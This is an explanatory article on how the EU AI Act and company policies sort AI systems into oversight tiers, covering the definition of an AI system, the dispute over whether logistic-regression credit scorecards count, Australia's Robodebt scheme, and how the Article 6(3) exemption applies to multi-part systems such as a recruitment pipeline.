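# AI systems that straddle the categories used to tier oversight

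## How oversight tiers sort AI systems

An oversight tier is a category of AI systems subject to the same duties. Legislators, AI companies and standards bodies each define a handful of tiers, with stricter duties for the higher ones. Under European law, for instance, the maker of a spam filter has no duties to the authorities, while the maker of software that ranks job applicants will soon have to manage its risks, keep logs and make human supervision possible. The trigger is the fact about a system that puts it in a tier, such as how it was built, what it can do or what people use it for. Most systems fit clearly into one tier. A borderline system meets the tests for two tiers, or doesn't clearly meet either, so the people responsible for it have to settle which duties apply before anyone can check whether they have met them.

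Regulators could instead judge each system individually, as medicines agencies do with each new drug. That works when products are few and each comes with years of trial data. AI systems arrive in far larger numbers, and most could do little harm. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, give a drafting-stage estimate that 85% of systems would carry no duties. Tiers let an authority focus on the rest. They also let a developer work out its obligations before spending money on a product, and firms with similar products can expect similar treatment.

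Tiers are crude because whoever writes them estimates the risk once for a whole category. They therefore impose the full duties on a harmless system inside the category and none on a dangerous one that falls outside it. Because the duties depend on whether a system meets the category's criteria, a narrow factual question about a program can decide whether its maker faces months of compliance work or none.

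### What triggers a tier

Some triggers concern how the system was built. The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. This includes a program that has learned from old staff records to predict who will resign, but not a payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly wage. The legal distinction does not exactly match the one between learned and hand-written software, but the maker usually knows the relevant facts from the start.

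A system's tier can also depend on its abilities. An AI company may decide that a model able to break into a defended computer network without human help needs stronger safeguards than one that cannot, whoever the customers are. The company cannot determine such an ability from the design, so it has to train the model, at least in part, and then test it.

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by how they are used. A model that scores short texts carries no particular duties when a shop uses it to sort customer emails by urgency. If a recruiter uses the same model to sort CVs, it matches one of the high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, which also include exam scoring and credit scoring. The evidence of use comes from what the seller advertises and what the buyer does, rather than from the model itself.

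### The AI Act in outline

The Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the Parliament, the EU's two lawmaking chambers, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing describes the resulting law as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. One product can therefore be classified in both ways.

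| Category | What puts something in it | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | One of nine listed practices, such as social scoring | A ban | 2 February 2025 (the ninth practice: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | A listed sensitive use, such as recruitment | Risk management, logs, data quality, human oversight, registration | 2 December 2027 |
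| High-risk systems, Annex I | A safety role in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Similar requirements, fitted to product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Direct contact with people, or synthetic content | Telling people that they face a machine; marking the content | 2 August 2026 |
| All other systems | None of the above | No duties; voluntary codes | No date |
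| General-purpose models | Breadth of ability | Technical documentation, and more for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |

The prohibited practices include emotion recognition in workplaces and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. In 2026, the Parliament and the Council added a ninth, which concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented.

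Among the systems the Act permits, those in the high-risk tier are subject to the heaviest duties. Most of these duties fall on the provider, defined as whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Before releasing a system, the provider needs a risk management system, sound data, logging and a design that allows human oversight. It must also give instructions to deployers, who use the system professionally. Duties in the transparency tier are much lighter. A chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

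The Commission draws these levels as a pyramid with four layers, but a system can belong to more than one. Transparency duties can apply on top of high-risk ones. A recruitment chatbot that scores candidates, for example, has to meet the high-risk requirements and also tell candidates that it is an AI system.

Models have their own track because the Act treats a model as a component, which becomes part of a system once someone adds other pieces, such as a user interface. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, together with an ability to generate language, images or audio. Above a second, higher threshold, which the Commission can adjust, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as presenting systemic risk. Training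 compute measures what went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do, but anyone with the training records can count it.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6(1) of the Act, read with Annex I, is the product-safety route. It covers a system that the provider intends as a safety component of a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a system that is itself such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. An AI safety component in a surgical robot is a typical case. This route does not apply where the manufacturer may certify the product alone.

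An AI system's tier can depend on whether it counts as a safety component. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines include prevention, monitoring for harmful situations and supervision of another system among safety functions, but exclude performance optimisation and quality control. The 2026 amendments similarly narrowed the legal definition, so a function that only assists users or improves efficiency is not automatically high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody.

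Even then, the rules depend on the product, so two safety components of the same design can reach the same tier but face different requirements. The Act applies its high-risk framework directly to toys, radio equipment and medical devices, but relies on existing sectoral laws to take up the AI requirements for cars, aircraft and trains. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from the direct group to the sectoral one, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules.

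The other route, Article 6(2) with Annex III, does not require a physical product. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists uses within each area. A system with a listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses under set conditions.

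On both routes, classification depends heavily on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider also makes the first classification, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe as a self-assessment supervised by national market surveillance authorities. So the provider, which would bear the cost of a higher tier, both writes the evidence and assesses it first, and the authorities check afterwards.

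### Where the law stands

The duties of the Act's high-risk tier do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than the original Act provided, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a delay of one year.

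Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Official Journal lists. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

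The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones both the duties and the classification rules, except Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to classify systems. No authority has yet enforced these rules, so what is known so far about how high-risk systems are sorted comes only from the statute, draft guidance and practice exercises.

The guidelines were due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 June, and Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects the final version before the high-risk duties begin. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the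 firm expects surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version of the guidelines. FPF's timeline, which includes the July amendments, lists them as still to come. The Commission had promised to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, before adoption. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a summary of the board's session on 18 November, mentions regulatory sandboxes, AI literacy and prohibited practices, but not classification. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the 24 November issue of a biweekly digest, doesn't mention final guidelines either, though it covers a much smaller item, a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Each omission is weak evidence on its own, but a specialist newsletter would be unlikely to leave out the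 adoption of a text that providers have awaited since February. For now, providers who want the Commission's reading of a doubtful case have the May draft to work from.

### Tiers outside the law

Companies that train the most capable models have written their own tiers as if-then rules. If a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon, the company must protect the model's files against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies of this kind. These policies let a company commit to demanding safeguards in advance but put them in place only when a model needs them. They also rely heavily on testing. A quick test that fails to find the dangerous ability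 is not enough to keep a model in the lower tier, because the company has to show with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold.

Engineers were grading software by risk long before anyone wrote a policy that sorts AI systems into oversight tiers. An integrity level is a grade in a software safety standard that sets how rigorous the development evidence must be, and standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plant all use some version of it. The grade usually depends on the software's job in the larger machine and what happens if it fails. In a car, a fault in the music player software annoys the driver, while a fault in the braking software can kill, so the braking team has to produce far more evidence, including requirements that reviewers can trace to individual lines of code, more thorough tests, and checks by people outside the team.

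### How a system can fail to fit

A system can resist this sorting in several ways, and a single product may combine them.

Systems that mix different kinds of components are harder to tier when the tier depends on how a system is built or what it does. Suppose a bank's loan software uses a fixed rule to turn away applicants under eighteen, a trained model to score the rest, and another fixed rule to cap the amount. The fixed rules are deterministic components, whose behaviour people specified, and the scoring model is a learned component, whose behaviour came from training on data. Credit scoring is a listed use, so this version looks high-risk. Now suppose the trained model only reads figures from scanned payslips and a fixed formula does the scoring. The software still scores people's credit and contains a learned component, but that component no longer does the scoring, so it is less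 obvious whether the tier should depend on the learned component or the whole system.

Capability thresholds are hard to apply because capabilities are hard to measure. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Test results are therefore estimates with a margin of error, but the tiers have exact cutoffs. Two competent teams can test the same model near a cutoff and place it in different tiers.

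Sometimes people disagree about what they are classifying. A company may train one model, sell it inside a consumer app with strict filters, and offer trusted security researchers a version that refuses fewer requests. A tier could apply to the model, to each product or to each form of access, and the choice can change which tier is assigned.

A trigger that depends on purpose is hardest to apply to systems with many uses. A general assistant can draft a birthday message and then rank ten job applicants. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the classification of such a system depends largely on how the provider describes it. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the whole system counts as high-risk. Forbidding a high-risk use in the terms of service does not prevent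 this if the advertising promotes that use.

Systems change after they are classified. Providers retrain models and add tools, and customers find uses that nobody planned for. The Commission says in its Frequently Asked Questions that a system's evolution has in principle no legal consequences, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management, and that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial, roughly, when it was not foreseen in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Customers can also change a system's classification. For example, a company that buys a chatbot that is not high-risk and uses it to screen job applicants may take on the provider's duties.

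## Where AI ends and ordinary software begins in the AI Act

A program must count as an AI system before it can be assigned to a tier of the AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems make this the first condition. The Act imposes no duties for software outside its definition of an AI system, whatever that software does. The bans also apply only to AI systems, so a social-scoring program outside the definition does not fall under the ban on social scoring. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, well ahead of the high-risk duties.

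### The seven elements

The definition is in Article 3(1). The European Commission, in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding document with the reference C(2025) 5053, divides it into seven elements:

1. An AI system is a "machine-based system".
2. It is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".
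4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives".
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments".

Most elements of the Act's definition of an AI system exclude almost no software. All software runs on machines, nearly all of it has some objective, and any output can influence an environment if somebody acts on it. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that never changes after release can still qualify.

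The European Commission interprets the Act's autonomy requirement broadly. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Under the Commission's interpretation, a program meets this requirement even if a person types in the data, as long as the program then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a 2026 workshop paper by Villalobos-Quesada, finds it difficult to identify software that would fail to meet it.

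The remaining criterion is inference. Under recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the definition should not cover "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". In the everyday sense of the word, a payroll program infers a wage from hours worked, but the European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when developers use a technique that lets the system derive its own way of getting from input to output. On that reading, a program's classification depends mainly on whether people wrote its rule or the system derived it.

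Recital 12 names two families of techniques that can make software an AI system, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". In the second, people write down facts and rules, and an engine draws conclusions from them. A program made entirely of deterministic components can therefore be an AI system if it reasons with its rules in this way. This boundary is much harder to draw than one between learned and hand-written software.

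The Act's definition of AI was originally wider. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission defined AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex, which included statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Council dropped that group from its December 2022 position. The final Act has no annex of techniques and follows the wording of the OECD's existing definition. Logistic regression clearly fell under the 2021 definition, but its status is now uncertain because it is both a statistical approach and a standard machine-learning method.

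### What the Commission includes and excludes

The Commission's examples are easiest to judge in pairs. The included systems below come from paragraphs 33 to 39 and 55 of the definition guidelines, and the excluded ones come from paragraphs 42 to 51.

| Type of software | Inside the definition | Outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Early expert systems for medical diagnosis; deduction engines | A database filter that finds last month's customers |
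| Search | Search and optimisation methods | A chess program that uses minimax search |
| Learning from data | Spam filters; fraud detection | Learned approximations inside a physics-based weather model; learned allocation of satellite bandwidth |
| Prediction | Energy-use forecasts from smart meters and weather data | Forecasts that repeat an average, such as last week's mean temperature |

Some of the pairs make sense. A diagnostic expert system combines many rules to reach a conclusion that no single rule contains, while a database filter checks one condition at a time. The energy forecast involves finding complex correlations, while the temperature forecast takes one line of arithmetic.

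The European Commission's treatment of search methods is harder to defend. A minimax chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest reply. That is a search method, and the Commission lists search methods as AI in paragraph 39. In paragraph 48, however, it excludes the chess program as a "classical heuristic" because such programs apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. Expert systems don't learn from data either, yet paragraph 39 counts them as AI. Paragraph 55 adds to the confusion by mentioning "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic expert systems in paragraph 39.

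The weather example has a different logic. A forecasting model solves physical equations for the atmosphere, but some processes, such as turbulence and the formation of cloud droplets, take too long to compute in full. A learned component can estimate them quickly and pass the results to the physics. The Commission excludes this arrangement because the learning only speeds up an established method. The component's origin in training data, which would normally settle the matter, here counts for less than its job. (Systems that join AI and non-AI parts raise further problems of their own.)

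### Whether the reasons are consistent

In paragraph 41 of its guidelines, the European Commission excludes some systems because they infer only narrowly, with a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 23, where the Commission accepts that an AI system need not adapt at all. If a frozen model can be AI, a system cannot be excluded for failing to adjust. Perhaps the Commission means that the output must respond to the input in a rich enough way. Inference would then be a matter of degree, but the guidelines provide no scale for measuring it.

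The treatment of basic data processing has a similar flaw. Paragraph 46 limits the term to systems that involve no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". Yet in paragraph 42 the Commission counts optimisation systems as basic data processing while conceding that they can infer, and its examples include machine-learning models, which learned when they were built. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) also finds a conflict with recital 12, which lists learning, reasoning and modelling as alternatives, so any one of them should be enough to take a system beyond basic data processing.

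In paragraph 42, the Commission also suggests that use "in consolidated manner for many years" could be an indication that a system does only basic processing. A method's age is some evidence about its risk, because users have had time to learn how it fails, but it isn't evidence about whether a rule came from data. Age also sorts the Commission's own examples wrongly. Expert systems for diagnosis date from the 1970s and count as AI, while learned approximations in weather models are fairly recent and don't. ICCL calls the reasoning bizarre, and the law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, considers it "hardly a principled basis" for drawing the line. The Commission did write only that long use "could be" an indication. But the argument from age isn't needed to protect older systems, because a transitional clause cited in a footnote to the same sentence already does so.

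In paragraph 49 the Commission also excludes every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning, "due to its performance". Its examples are a program that always predicts the historical average share price and one that estimates how long a support request will take from the mean of past requests. Excluding these is harmless, but the wording covers much more, because it makes a system's legal status depend on how well a simpler program would do the same job. A large neural network that performed no better than an average would be excluded, however opaque it was, and would be included again if the data shifted and it began to outperform the average. Villalobos-Quesada points out that the Commission gives no threshold for the comparison. The paragraph could be limited to programs that only compute an average,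 but then performance would no longer be the reason for excluding them.

### One credit scorecard, built in three ways

Suppose a bank wants a scorecard for consumer loans. It records three facts about each applicant: the number of missed payments in the past year, whether debts exceed 40% of income, and whether the applicant has held the same job for over two years. Everyone starts with the same number of points, and the bank lends to applicants above a cut-off.

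An experienced credit officer sets the points on the expert's card by judgement, subtracting 20 for each missed payment and 30 for heavy debts, and adding 10 for a steady job.

For the regression card, an analyst takes the bank's past loans and fits a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a borrower will repay:

ln(odds) = b₀ − 0.69 × missed payments − 1.04 × heavy debts + 0.35 × steady job

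The analyst chose the three facts, but the software found the coefficients by searching for the values that make the recorded repayments and defaults most probable. Lenders often convert such an equation into points so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds. If 20 points double them, one unit of ln(odds) is worth 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9 points. A missed payment then subtracts 20 points, heavy debts subtract 30, and a steady job adds 10. With these invented figures, the regression card is identical to the expert's.

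For the third version, the analyst gives the same loans to software that builds a tree ensemble, a set of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree splits applicants with questions such as "more than one missed payment?", and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The score is the sum of the trees' outputs. With only three simple inputs, there is little for the ensemble to capture that the regression missed, so suppose its scores are within a point or two of those from the other cards.

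The expert's card falls outside the definition because a person wrote every number on it and adding up points involves no chain of reasoning. If the officer had written several hundred interlocking rules and an engine to work through them, the card would begin to resemble the expert systems in paragraph 39, and its status would be less certain.

The tree ensemble counts as AI under the Act because it learned from examples with known outcomes, which is how the European Commission describes supervised learning in paragraph 33. Only a literal reading of paragraph 49 could exclude it, and the Commission can hardly have intended that result. On that reading, if logistic regression is "a basic statistical learning rule", the ensemble would be excluded because a basic rule has matched its performance.

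The regression card is the unclear case. The description of supervised learning fits it as well as it fits the ensemble. But in paragraph 42 the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, and systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation techniques, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself, or only tools that make regression faster to compute. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the second reading is more likely. ICCL reaches a similar result through paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts better computational performance with adjustments to a system's decision-making model. ICCL argues that a regression that decides about people belongs with the latter and is in scope.

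The heading above paragraph 42 and the examples below it favour the narrow exclusion. The argument from long use favours the broad exclusion, since it applies much better to a method as old as regression than to learned weather components. The Act itself seems to favour counting a regression card as AI, because people did not "solely" define a rule whose numbers came from loan records. A bank that treats its card as ordinary software is relying on one ambiguous sentence in a non-binding document.

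The credit-scoring part of the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines covers scores given as a number, a ranking or a label, and distinguishes mortgages from holiday loans, but doesn't mention the modelling technique. The bank also can't use the Article 6(3) filter, which is closed to systems that profile people. So, depending on whether it counts as AI, the regression card carries either all the high-risk duties from December 2027 or none of them, and a rejected applicant could not tell it from the expert's card.

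Villalobos-Quesada met the same difficulty when she applied the seven elements to SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates the probability of rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, and training determined the coefficients. The deployed model is a fixed formula that a person could calculate by hand. She found autonomy and inference during development but little or none of either in use. Neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how to weigh the two phases, so she could not conclude whether SPIDeRR is an AI system.

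### The dispute over regression

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* that the Commission's guidelines were late because its departments disagreed over whether logistic regression, a common tool in credit scoring, should fall under the Act. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines reads like the result of such a disagreement. According to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, an exclusion could be "hugely impactful" because it would release many credit and insurance systems from the high-risk duties.

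Banks and insurers treated the exclusion as settled, then began to worry about losing it. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 financial firms, cites indications that the Commission's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The committee argues that regression models have a fully specified structure, that anyone can trace their results, and that firms have made investment decisions based on the guidelines. It also lists classical expert systems in health insurance as non-AI, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 39 of the guidelines.

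The most detailed defence is the German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026). It argues that generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, do not meet the autonomy, adaptiveness and inference elements of the Act's definition of AI. Adaptiveness is optional under the definition, so lacking it does not exclude a model. On autonomy and inference, the actuaries argue that experts specify the whole equation, including its parameters, and that every output follows reproducibly from it. But they also say that the parameters are estimated statistically from selected data. Reproducibility doesn't distinguish these models from AI either, since a frozen tree ensemble also returns the same score for the same applicant.

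Their argument about incentives is better. If a transparent model carries the same duties as an opaque one, firms lose a reason to choose the transparent model. The association illustrates the difference with a motor-insurance example on synthetic data, in which a linear model's predictions change smoothly with the driver's age while a neural network's jump in places. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns how easily someone can check a model, which the Act's definition doesn't mention.

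In an opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) used much the same argument to propose instead that linear and logistic regression be excluded from the high-risk tier when banks use them for credit scoring, unless they form part of a more complex AI system. Such models could still be AI systems, so the bans would continue to cover them. This is more honest than stretching the word "infer", because it presents the exemption as a judgement about risk. That judgement is open to question, though. An analyst can see the weight that a regression gives to an applicant's postcode, but the weight may still disadvantage an ethnic group. The high-risk duties on data quality and human oversight address that danger as well as opacity.

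According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, wrote to the EU institutions in April that insurers' linear models are not autonomous and should be outside the Act. EIOPA's follow-up in July, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), concerns the high-risk tier. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition of an AI system in point 1 of Article 3, since the changes to that article in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* start at point 14. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL calls the unchanged definition a major source of uncertainty. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuaries, expects the final high-risk guidelines to decide whether life and health insurance pricing models are covered.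 The European Commission's May draft describes a high-risk life-insurance system that relies on mortality tables but does not specify the kind of model.

Critics disagree about whether the uncertainty will lead people to apply the Act too narrowly or too broadly. Spinhoven (2025), in *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, expects some providers to escape their duties by claiming that a model is too simple to be AI. Villalobos-Quesada has seen people in her own research group treat simple statistics as AI out of caution. Both seem plausible, since a lender can save a great deal by staying outside the Act, while a university hospital has more to lose from a mistake. Linklaters doubts that the uncertainty matters much in practice, because the Act's main obligations fall on narrow categories. Most borderline software is outside those categories, but credit scoring and life insurance are in one of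 them.

### Robodebt and the harm that fixed rules can do

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, on the assumption that such software is simpler and easier to control. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of simple software doing serious harm. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments it believed people should not have received.

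The scheme used income averaging. Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office generally held earnings for the whole year. Where the records disagreed and the person did not produce payslips or other proof, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefits. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then spend six months unemployed and correctly report no income. Averaging would give A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the person would appear to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits and would have a debt to repay.

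Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not comply with social security law. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

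Robodebt calculated debts by dividing by 26 and subtracting. People wrote that rule, so a European version would fall outside the AI Act under recital 12. A learned model that estimated the same debts would be high-risk, even if it was more accurate, because Annex III lists AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Spinhoven makes a similar point with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. That case is less clear-cut because the authority also used a risk model that learned from data, as Amnesty International reported in 2021.

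Robodebt partly supports the usual reply that other law covers such software. It broke existing Australian law, and a court challenge ended income averaging, but that took more than four years. High-risk duties would have required testing, documentation and human oversight before the first debt notice went out, although officials who had disregarded legal advice might have disregarded those duties too.

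In the EU, data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, whatever technique it uses. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. All three scorecards could fall under that rule. Banks also point to their supervisors, and the German Banking Industry Committee lists independent validation, regular back-testing and a full audit trail among the checks its members already carry out. These are real safeguards, but bank supervisors exist to keep banks sound, and a scorecard can unfairly turn away creditworthy people without endangering the bank. The European Central Bank, in the same opinion that recommends the exemption for regression, acknowledges that bank supervisors have different priorities from the authorities under the AI Act and generally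 "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of it.

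## How a system made of several components is classified

A credit scorecard is a single formula to classify, but most business software combines several programs, often from different suppliers. Many of these programs would be harmless on their own. For the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, Article 6(3) can exempt a program with a minor task from the high-risk tier. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the program loses that exemption when it works as part of a larger system that influences decisions about people. AI components in physical products face a different test, which concerns safety.

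### The Article 6(3) filter

A system with a listed use is exempt if it meets any of four conditions. The conditions below follow Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July changes. The examples come from the European Commission's draft, which takes some of them from recital 53 of the Act.

| Condition | A system that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
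|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| (b) It improves the result of a finished human activity | Polishes a text that someone has drafted | Offering a substantially different result |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Finds anomalies in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from old grades and proposing new ones |
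| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

Conditions (a) and (d) overlap, but a preparatory task has to come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Condition (c) allows the most influence, since a person may change a finished decision after the system has flagged it. Before doing so, the person must review the case properly, including the material behind the original decision.

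The general test in Article 6(3) is whether a system poses a significant risk of harm, and one way to pass is not to materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission doesn't treat the general test as a separate requirement, so a provider that meets one of the four conditions need not also prove that the risk is low. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of whether the system materially influences the decision, so in practice that influence settles most doubtful cases. For example, sorting applications by school grade leaves every child with the same chances, but sorting them by promise does not.

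Adding a person who approves each output doesn't by itself move a system to a lower oversight tier either. The European Commission considers human involvement relevant only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. A system that ranks job applicants therefore stays in the same tier even if a recruiter can overrule its rankings.

The filter never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict how long they will stay in a job would be. The people profiled don't have to be the ones the decision is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company uses a system to check whether its hiring decisions depart from its earlier pattern, which could satisfy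 condition (c). But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it is high-risk.

This rule is blunt because it applies however little the profile affects anyone. But it spares authorities from having to argue about how much influence the profile has in the cases that matter most. Much of Annex III concerns judgements about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, so the filter mostly exempts clerical tools.

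A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasons before releasing the system and register the system in an EU database. The EU's 2026 amendments simplified registration but kept both duties.

### When several parts count as one system

A provider could try to use the filter by dividing a product into small pieces. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could split it into one program that extracts skills from CVs, another that counts how many of those skills appear in the job advertisement, and a third that sorts the applicants by that count. The company could describe each program as performing a narrow procedural task, even though together they still rank applicants.

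The European Commission judges systems made of several components as a whole to prevent what it calls circumvention "by system design". Under paragraph 75 of the draft, AI systems that form part of a larger one count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If that purpose is a listed use, the combination is high-risk, and the parts lose any exemptions they would have had on their own. The same applies to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions and often call on other programs to do so, if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

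Paragraph 76 limits the rule by letting a procedural or preparatory function connected to a high-risk system keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and its output does not feed into anything that materially influences an individual case. A separable function is outside the high-risk classification, and so needs no exemption, if the provider puts it into service independently and it contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields reads this as a limited carve-out.

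The European Commission offers no test for separability. One possible test is whether removing the part would change the result for anybody. An interview scheduler would count as separable, since the same people would get interviews if a secretary booked them by phone. A text-recognition program that reads scanned CVs would not, because its mistakes can affect who gets an interview. Mistakes by almost any other program that handles the applications could do the same.

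Paragraph 90 is even stricter if read literally. There, the European Commission denies the filter to any part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the whole system must serve a high-risk purpose. An exempt tool for filing documents would then lose its exemption once it became part of an agent's workflow, whatever the agent was doing. The Commission probably did not intend this. The sentence cites paragraph 72, which is about something else, and presumably should cite paragraph 75, which contains the condition.

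### A recruitment pipeline, part by part

Suppose a logistics company receives 1,000 applications for warehouse supervisor jobs. A CV parser, a learned component, copies each applicant's qualifications and work history into a table. A rule written by the personnel manager then rejects everyone with less than two years of warehouse experience. A ranking model, trained on the company's past hires, scores the remaining applicants and displays the top 30. A recruiter reads those 30 applications and invites six people to an interview.

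On its own, the parser is exempt. Its use is a listed one because it helps to process job applications, but the European Commission's *Employment* page lists as exempt a system that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Either condition would exempt the parser. The profiling rule does not apply because the parser does not evaluate people.

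The experience rule is a deterministic check on one number, so it is not an AI system, much like the database filter that the Commission places outside the Act's definition. On its own it has no tier and needs no exemption, even though it rejects more people outright than any other part of the pipeline.

The ranking model is high-risk. The European Commission classifies a similar matching and ranking tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override them. The filter also does not apply to the model because predicting how well a person will do a job is profiling.

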